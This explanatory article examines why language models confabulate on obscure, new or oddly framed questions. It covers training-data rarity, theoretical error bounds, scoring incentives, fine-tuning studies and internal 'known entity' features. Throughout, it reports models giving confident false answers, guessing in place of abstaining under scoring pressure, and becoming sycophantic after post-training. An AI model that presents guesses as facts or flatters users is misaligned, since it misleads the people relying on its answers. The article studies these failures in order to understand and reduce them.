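# Distribution shift and confabulation: why language models make up answers to niche scientific, legal and new-product questions

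## What confabulation and distribution shift mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. These models answer a very wide range of questions correctly, but they also give false answers in the same fluent, confident prose. They do this more often when a question is about something obscure or new, or is put in an unusual form. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations or confabulations. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the questions people ask it.

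STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, which means it carries fats. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" The model answered that the protein is a "negative regulator of the mTOR pathway" and named the two molecular complexes that it supposedly inhibits. When asked again, the model gave other answers: it said that the protein organises the cell's internal skeleton, suppresses an enzyme involved in making sperm and egg cells, or regulates fat metabolism in the liver. Only the last has anything to do with fats. All four answers are specific, grammatical and full of real biological terms.

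Newer models do this too. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know.

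### From next-word prediction to an assistant

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). To write, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

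Since each token comes from a random draw, the same question can bring different answers on different runs, as it did with STARD10.

Developers first fit these probabilities to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the text people wrote as probable as possible. It favors true sentences only to the extent that they are likelier than false ones in the data. This is enough for the model to learn spelling and grammar, because the same patterns recur millions of times, but a person's date of birth can't be inferred from any pattern. Kalai and colleagues use the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" (he is the first author). A base model has ample evidence that a date comes next and perhaps none about which date, so it may well complete the sentence with a wrong one. The training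 text also ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and nothing later is in the model.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations and reward answers that human raters prefer. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that this makes the model helpful but also sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with whoever is asking. A model can also learn abstention during post-training, which means declining to answer or stating that it does not know.

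A model's calibration can get worse at this stage. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same test applies to a model's probabilities for its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that the version after reinforcement learning (training by reward) was less so.

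### Two senses of confabulation

The broad definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), confabulation is the phenomenon in which AI systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content in response to prompts". That includes answers that depart from the user's own material or contradict something earlier in the conversation, and it includes invented citations. A claim has grounding when a source exists and supports it, and an invented citation gives a claim only the appearance of grounding. NIST notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" for ascribing human traits to software. ("Confabulation" is a word from neurology, so it is not obviously an improvement.)

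This definition does not consider why an answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues do, and they call an answer a confabulation only if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. Their method, semantic entropy, compares the meanings of several answers to the same question, so it can detect only errors that vary between answers.

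Kalai's birthday is a clear example of the narrow sense. When asked for the date three times and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01" (day first). Kalai and colleagues report that the real date is in autumn.

For unfamiliar questions, the narrow sense leaves out too much because it excludes false answers that the model repeats on every run, which a strong association in the training data can produce. A lawyer who files an invented case is no better off if the model would have invented it again. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* focuses instead on whether the model had enough knowledge to support an answer, and treats inconsistency as the sign that it did not. But a model can lack the knowledge and still answer consistently. Farquhar and his co-authors are right that lumping different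 mechanisms together is unhelpful, but we can separate the mechanisms and still use the broad word for the result.

### Distribution shift, and why it is hard to pin down

Statisticians distinguish two main forms of distribution shift. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, a test for models that handle images as well as text, set them out formally. Write x for an input and y for its correct label. In covariate shift the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not:

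P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

In semantic shift, the test data includes labels that had zero probability in training. For a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, a pencil sketch of a cat is a covariate shift and a photograph of a horse is a semantic shift. A language model meets something like covariate shift when a user asks about a well-known fact in strange wording, and something like semantic shift when a user asks about a protein that no training document mentions.

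The analogy fits a language model only loosely. Anyone can check that "horse" is not one of the cat-and-dog program's two categories, but a model trained on much of the web has no such list. Lin and colleagues argue that for such models the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is ill-defined, because concepts shade into one another, and that collecting very rare categories does not guarantee a real shift. NIST observes that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources, so outsiders usually cannot check whether the training set holds forty pages about an obscure enzyme, one forum post, or nothing.

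Lin and colleagues describe a line of research that labels an input as out-of-distribution if the model gets it wrong and in-distribution if the model gets it right. This labeling may be sensible for building a filter that rejects risky inputs, but it makes "distribution shift causes errors" true by definition. To test that claim, researchers need a measure of unfamiliarity that does not depend on the errors. They can count the documents that mention a thing, compare its date with the model's knowledge cutoff, or ask about something they invented.

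Language models can confabulate even without distribution shift. In their mathematical argument, Kalai and colleagues assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and conclude that a calibrated base model still makes errors on facts with too little support in the data. They concede that this assumption is unrealistic and expect distribution shift to raise error rates further.

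"Unfamiliar" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies:

- A niche item is real but rare in the training data, like STARD10, or a birthday that appeared once in an obituary. More data or a search may supply the answer.
- An item newer than the knowledge cutoff is absent however large the model is. A search can still find it.
- A private fact, such as an unlisted birthday, was never published, so a search fails as well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives unanswerable questions of this sort as the reason accuracy will never reach 100%.
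- A question can also take an unusual form while its subject is familiar.

Kalai and colleagues give "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as their example of an unusual form. The choice is odd because the riddle is old and surely on the web; an altered version would be a better test. Their letter-counting example is more instructive. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Perhaps few people write about such counts, in which case distribution shift would explain the errors. But DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company, writes out intermediate steps, and it spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues think a poor model is the more likely explanation, because V3 processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the letters.

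### Where the wrong answers come from

Four quantities determine how many questions a model answers wrongly:

share answered wrongly = u·a·w + (1 − u)·e

Here u is the share of questions whose answer the model lacks, a is the chance that it answers such a question anyway, w is the chance that this answer is wrong, and e is the error rate on questions whose answer the model has.

How large w is depends on the question. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so w is close to 1. It is exactly 1 for a fabricated item, a thing that experimenters made up, if the model describes it as real. With only fabricated items u is 1 as well, and the formula shrinks to a. That makes invented names a clean way to measure the readiness to answer. In the tests behind *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial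 phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe, with a prompt that expressly allowed "NA" for unknown species. Of 11,399 responses, 33.6% assigned a nonexistent species to a group. The range ran from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The full-size gpt-5 rejected 97.5% of the names, slightly fewer than its small sibling, so size alone does not settle a. (A program that always printed "NA" would have scored perfectly, of course. The test reveals nothing about knowledge.)

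The causes of confabulation affect different terms. Thin training data raises u. A faulty internal decision to answer raises a, for instance when a name looks familiar but the model has no facts about it. External pressure to answer, from scoring rules, training rewards and the wording of the request, also raises a.

Learned correlations mostly affect w, because they determine what the model guesses. The guess is right, and w falls, if the correlation holds for the question asked, but the guess is wrong if the correlation is spurious, meaning that it held in the training data and fails here. A strong association can also raise e by overriding a fact that the model reproduces on other occasions.

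Ambiguous questions mainly affect e. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and a model that answers about cellphones. That answer may be accurate but still useless. A false premise, something untrue that the question takes for granted, does more damage because any answer that accepts it is wrong, so w goes to 1. It can also cause errors on subjects that the model otherwise handles well.

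The first three quantities multiply, so the first term is zero if any one of them is zero, however large the others are. This is true of a model that has enormous gaps in its knowledge but always abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Halving both u and a cuts the term to a quarter.

The formula depends on u, which nobody can observe directly, and lacking an answer is a matter of degree, because a model may recall a fact under one wording of a question but not another. The formula also doesn't count questions that a model declines despite having the answer, so a model that declines every question gets a perfect score of zero.

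### Three hallucination rates

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for at least three different measures. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 45 wrongly, and declines 15. Its hallucination rate is 45% as a share of all questions, 53% as a share of the 85 it answered, and 75% as a share of the 60 it did not answer correctly.

None of them identifies the cause. The model might lack the answers to 60 questions, answer 45 of these wrongly and make no mistakes on the other 40 (u = 0.6, a = 0.75, w = 1, e = 0). Or it might lack the answers to 50, answer 35 of these wrongly, and also get 10 wrong of the 50 it has answers to (u = 0.5, a = 0.7, w = 1, e = 0.2). Abstaining more often when it lacks the answer could remove every error in the first case but would leave 10 in the second.

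The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They published each model's accuracy and its score when each wrong answer loses a point, and subtraction gives the shares of wrong answers and unanswered questions. They use "hallucination rate" to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions.

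| Model | Right | Wrong (of all) | Declined | Wrong among answers given | Wrong among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |

The published scores are rounded, so the last column could be off by a few points, but Gemini 3 Pro is still the best of the four on two measures and the worst on the third. It had the right answer far more often than the others, and when it didn't, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know what share of the given answers are wrong. The last column comes closest to a, and it is useful to an engineer working on abstention.

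Dividing a model's hallucination rate by its accuracy gives a meaningless ratio if the two are percentages of different sets of questions. The blog Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and divides one by the other to report about 1.5 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. But the two rates add up to 143%, so they cannot both be shares of all questions. If the 86% refers to the 43 questions in 100 that the model did not get right, the model gave about 37 wrong answers and 57 right ones, or about 0.65 wrong answers for each right one.

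Differing definitions also make studies hard to compare. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources but did not pool their numbers, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

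## How rare facts in the training data become wrong answers

Models repeat falsehoods from the web, but Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained only on true sentences would write some false ones. Writing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and no training method can teach a model to tell them apart when the fact in question is missing from the training data. From this they derive a minimum error rate for base models, which depends on how many facts appear in the training data exactly once.

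A model makes no errors if it always abstains or only recites error-free training documents. But such a model is bad at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining. The proof therefore concerns models that fit the training text well. It doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time.

### Producing an answer and judging one

Imagine a test that involves classifying statements as valid or as errors. Half are true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text. The other half are plausible errors, picked uniformly at random from the set E of all such errors. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise.

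A model used in this way can fail the test by accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to the test error. But the model writes any statement it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, so each false statement it accepts adds at least twice as much to the error rate of its own text.

The model can also fail by rejecting true statements. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output also consists of low-probability statements. Very little of that output can be true, because few true statements exist and each one in this group has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false, so a test error of 15% again means that almost 30% of the model's text is false.

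Adding the two cases gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. When the model answers questions, |V| and |E| count the valid and wrong answers to a single question. A birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones.

Now take a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training data. A sensible model that has to name a date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date in the test. That is correct for all the false dates and wrong for the true one, so it misclassifies half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, for a calibrated model. (The actual error rate of a uniform guess is 364/365, or 99.7%.)

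A better training method would not help, because what a model learns cannot depend on a date it never saw. The proof therefore treats the correct date as if it were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the model accepts, its expected misclassification rate is one half.

### The bound

The remaining step is to estimate how often a question will be about a fact missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimator, in which the chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. We can see why by removing one training statement at random and treating it as a new question. The remaining data lacks the answer exactly when the removed statement was the only one about that fact.

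In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, this yields the following inequality, which holds with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of facts and training examples:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the share of the base model's responses that are false, when questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data.
- N is the number of training examples, each a question with its response.
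- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N.
- min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.
- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N allows for luck in the sample, and shrinks as N grows.
- δ compares two probabilities for the set of responses that the model rates above 1/min|E|: the probability that the model gives to the whole set, and the probability that the training distribution gives to it. δ is the difference between them, and it is zero if the model is calibrated at that cutoff.

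For birthdays with sr = 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With a million training examples, the third term is 0.118, so the lower bound on err is about 0.08 before subtracting δ. With 100 million examples, the third term falls to 0.015 and the bound rises to about 0.18. With fewer than about 325,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues write that a pretrained model should err on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear exactly once. Strictly, for a perfectly calibrated model, the bound approaches about 19.5% as the data set grows.

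The theorem does not imply that models get wrong the facts they saw once. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple learning method with an error rate close to the minimum. It memorizes every answer in the data, guesses uniformly where it has none, and abstains as often as the training text does. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 0.201. All its errors are on birthdays it never saw, so it gets every once-seen birthday right. The once-seen facts only help estimate how many others are missing from the data.

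The singleton rate (sr) is also a share of training examples rather than of people. Suppose 100 birthday statements cover 20 people once each and 10 people eight times each. Two thirds of the people appear once, but sr is only 0.20. The ten people who appear repeatedly count for more because the theorem assumes that users also ask about them more often. If the distribution shifts and users mostly ask about obscure people, the error rate can be far above sr. When the model names a date for people missing from the data, the error rate is close to 364/365.

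### Facts and models outside the bound

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the theorem that left out questions and abstentions. The newer theorem includes both, so filling the training data with examples of "I don't know" does not remove the minimum error rate. A base model may abstain as often as its training text does, but not necessarily on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

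A model that abstained on every question it could not answer would avoid the bound's minimum error rate by having a large δ, because its probabilities would no longer match those of the training text. But pretraining tends to shrink δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss (which pretraining minimizes) as one scales the above-cutoff probabilities up or down, so if δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss.

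Post-training uses other objectives, so the bound doesn't set a minimum error rate for the finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues state that errors are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. They separately argue that assistants keep guessing because of how developers score them.

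The theorem also assumes that the right answer is equally likely to be any of the candidates. That is nearly true of birthdays but false of spelling, which follows patterns. Many niche questions fall between the two. For example, a surname is some evidence of nationality, so a model can guess a stranger's nationality much better than her birthday, but its errors can also be more systematic.

For facts that the data repeats often, sr is near zero and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues point out that this fits country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. It fits bibliographic references less well, because models are notorious for inventing them even though few should be singletons, given that people mention published work on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he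 completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. GPT-4o named the right university but gave the wrong title and a date one year off. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, and both invented other titles.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum, but something else must cause the errors above that minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database compiled from the same documents.

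### Whether larger models close the gap

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models' accuracy rose with the number of training documents relevant to a question, and Mallen and colleagues found that it rose with the popularity of the person or thing asked about. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) note in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that researchers usually took such results as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store rare facts. If so, a big enough model should answer questions about rare facts as accurately as questions about common ones.

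Larger models do better on rare things, but the gap between rare and common things has not closed. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested long-form answers about items of controlled popularity, including rivers. GPT-5 had the highest factual accuracy at every level of popularity, while the smaller Llama and Qwen models showed about a twofold difference between frequent and rare items. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided entities into three bands by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 200 from each. Popularity affected GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout differently.

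Calderon and colleagues explain part of what remains by separating two failures that an accuracy score lumps together: the model never stored the fact, or it stored the fact but does not produce it when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they gave each model the passage leading up to the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model was right in most of eight attempts on either task. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. A fact counted as known only if the model got most attempts right on each of the four.

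GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without first writing out some reasoning. Within the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were not encoded from 85% to 23%, while failures of recall took up a growing share of the errors. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show what happens to obscure facts:

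| Gemini 3 Pro, without reasoning | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Some of the contrast between the two rows comes from the scoring, because passing either of two tasks is much easier than passing all four questions. A model that passes any single task 98% of the time for popular facts and 90% of the time for rare ones, independently each time, would appear to encode 99.96% of popular facts and 99% of rare ones, and to recall 92% and 66% respectively. Real tasks about the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller than this, but the storage gap and the recall gap still can't be compared directly.

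The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models had stored the facts. When models built for reasoning wrote out intermediate steps, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, but only 5–20% of facts they had not encoded. These were single facts that needed no deduction. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap without closing it.

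In the earlier formula for wrong answers, scale has reduced u, the share of questions whose answer the model lacks, more than it has reduced e, the error rate on questions whose answer it has. But this finding is about Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues concede that its facts are relatively prominent. Even its least-read pages are public, well-organized text that developers want to train on. The study did not test far harder cases, such as a measurement that appears in a single methods section.

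Page views may also be a poor measure of rarity. *Think Before You Link* (2026) studied entity linking, the task of matching a mention of something to its encyclopedia entry. Performance fell more steeply for entities with sparse Wikidata records and articles in few language editions of Wikipedia than an analysis by page views would suggest. If the same is true of question answering, studies that rank facts by page views understate the difficulty of the rarest ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that work in this area often uses incompatible definitions and measures, so combining these results into a single curve would be unwise.

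### Tracing errors back to the training data

A more direct way to find out why a model made an error is to search its training data for the fact. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, did this for several kinds of error. They put 10,923 prompts to 14 models, the newest of them from 2024, and used software to split each response into separate claims and check them. GPT-4's rate of false claims ranged from a few percent for summaries and imported software packages to 86% for yes-or-no questions that required a justification. They then sorted the errors they traced into three types:

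- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the data contained the claim in a context that changed its meaning.
- Type C: neither was there, and the model overgeneralized.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. A large web crawl contains news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya.

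The mix of error types depended on the subject. Ravichander and colleagues asked models whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, using combinations that no senator matched. Models often named a senator anyway and got that senator's college wrong. For the Llama models, the senator's correct education was often in the data searched, so these were Type A errors.

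Type B errors were common with software packages. When the models wrote Python programs, they sometimes imported packages that are not in the public index. Between 38% (OLMo) and 72% (Llama-3-70B) of these package names occurred in the data searched. Some were private modules in someone's project, some were functions inside another package, and some came from programs in other languages. But the names include "my_class" and "your_module", which appear in any large collection of code, so a match is weak evidence that the model copied the name from a particular document.

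Ravichander and colleagues also asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The names in each pair rarely occurred in the same document, so the models probably had no false account to copy. Here they counted an error as Type A if the data gave both people's dates of birth and death alongside their names. This uses the label more loosely, because the model would have had to compare the dates to work out that the two never met.

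This tracing is approximate. Only OLMo, among the models traced, has public training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, a public web crawl, in place of Llama's data and the OpenWebText collection in place of OpenAI's. They searched for facts as the models had stated them, so they could have missed paraphrases. They also didn't retrain any model with a document removed, so they cannot show that any document caused an error.

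Even so, Type A errors are evidence that confabulation is not only a matter of missing facts. The simple learner in Kalai and colleagues' proof gets every fact in its data right, including those it saw once. A real model that makes a Type A error about a senator's education has failed either to store the fact or to retrieve it. Rarity may still have contributed, because one article containing the fact is enough to make an error Type A, and Ravichander and colleagues do not report how many articles contained it.

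Calderon and colleagues asked about the same facts in both directions, which holds rarity constant because the same number of documents lies behind both questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question reversed it, for example by giving the club and asking which band played its first show there. When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had evidently encoded the facts in both directions.

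Summaries are an even clearer case because the correct information is in the prompt. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from the models that summarized news articles best. In 83% of them, the model had misstated something from the article, often by attaching a claim to the wrong person or thing. The other 17% introduced a fact from outside the article.

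## How a model decides whether to answer an unfamiliar question

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer instead of stating a false one. The chance that it answers anyway is the term a in the formula for wrong answers. The model divides probability between "I don't know" and every possible answer as it writes, and no separate part of the program decides beforehand whether to answer. Training can raise or lower the probability of "I don't know", and can do so specifically for unfamiliar questions.

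### What fine-tuning teaches

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train the base model on a smaller set of questions paired with the responses they want. Some of these questions are about things the base model never learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns to treat all such questions alike. Since nothing in the base model links these questions to their answers, fine-tuning mostly makes the model likelier to produce whatever responses are common among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as the distribution of responses P that minimizes

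Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target response for example i, and L is the training loss. P does not depend on the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, it is the mix of responses that developers attached to the unfamiliar examples. If those responses are all specific facts, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions with specific-sounding facts.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. Then they fine-tuned three copies:

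- One copy learned the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Another learned the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. It increasingly declined as the test questions became less familiar.
- A control copy saw just as many "I don't know" responses, but attached to random questions. It declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

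The control rules out the simplest explanation, that any model trained on enough "I don't know" responses will decline when it should.

A multiple-choice experiment shows this blind guessing even more clearly. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on exam questions whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. They fine-tuned another copy on a set in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first copy's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

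Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, and declined when it scored zero.

For a biography, developers can't just replace the answer with "I don't know", because the model usually has some of the facts. Kang and colleagues instead rewarded true statements and penalized false ones, using a second model, called a reward model, to judge them. Reward models also guess when a subject is unfamiliar, and one whose unfamiliar training examples were all true rated other unfamiliar claims as true. Kang and colleagues therefore trained their reward model on text from the same base model, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects are mostly false. The writing model then produced far fewer false facts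 than one trained with a standard reward model, and about as many true ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a model with only ordinary fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with Kang and colleagues' reward model wrote that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

These experiments are interventions, and the TriviaQA results also held for a second model, Mistral 7B. But both models are small. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned each copy for a single task and tested it on questions of the same kind. They acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, which are probably more common.

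### Teaching the missing facts instead

Developers could also try to teach the model the facts it lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that this can make the model worse at recalling facts it already knows. They sorted factual questions by how often the base model, PaLM 2-S, answered them correctly, and counted a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and measured its accuracy on new questions.

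The table gives accuracy in percent for models fine-tuned on one type of fact. "Stopped early" means training ended when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. "Well-known facts" are those for which the base model's top answer was always correct.

| Facts used in fine-tuning | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
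|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes through unknown facts, the model got 44% of the well-known facts wrong. This training raises e, the error rate on questions whose answers the model has already learned.

A mixed data set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which might explain a drop in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by removing the unknown facts and training on the rest. With early stopping, the removal made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. After 50 passes, the models that had kept the unknown facts did clearly worse. A linear fit over all the training runs gives

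accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3N

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and N is the same for unknown facts. So each unknown fact learned does slightly more harm than a known one does good. On types of question that the fine-tuning data left out, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs.

The reason learning one fact should damage another is less clear. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of that fact's answer in irrelevant contexts. Gekhman and colleagues also used accuracy as a stand-in for confabulation and did not test whether the models would decline to answer, so their experiment is evidence about the harm from new facts and only indirectly about the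 decision to answer.

### What models do when they run out of facts

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave models the start of a numbered list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five. Smaller models mostly repeated items already on the list, while larger ones made up more new items. The same happened when the subject of the list was fabricated, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. In the Pythia family, made-up answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

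Models pretrained for longer also repeated themselves less and made up answers more often. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had the same effect, except on Llama 3 70B. After fine-tuning, that model often stopped early or changed the subject, but the items it did list were wrong about as often as before.

I don't think this shows that larger models are worse at declining. The Pythia models are base models, and a prompt that specifies 25 items and ends with "1." leaves them little room to decline. GPT-5 rejected nearly all the invented microbes when the prompt allowed it to. But the trend remained when the prompt left out the number 25. The larger Pythia models still made up more items than the smaller ones (6.2 against 2.9) and repeated fewer (9.7 against 16.4). Made-up items are a practical problem because ten plausible titles are much harder for a reader to notice than "blue" repeated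 ten times.

Ivgi and colleagues also told the instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they ran out. Nearly all the models made up more items with this instruction than without it.

### Recognizing a name

A model that declines mainly on unfamiliar questions must have some internal signal that separates them from familiar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. At each token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, x, which each of its layers updates. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

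x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Most of the weights a are zero for any given token. Each direction d is called a feature and often corresponds to something people can recognize.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on the last token of known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. The "unknown" feature was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and the "known" feature was active on the real names.

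To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature to the model's internal state made it decline to answer almost every time. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. As a control, they also added random features. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

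They also produced a misfire on purpose. The chat model declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when they added the "known" feature. The intervention was crude, since the added vector was about twice the size of the model's existing state. The experiment shows that false recognition can cause confabulation, but not how often it does so in normal use.

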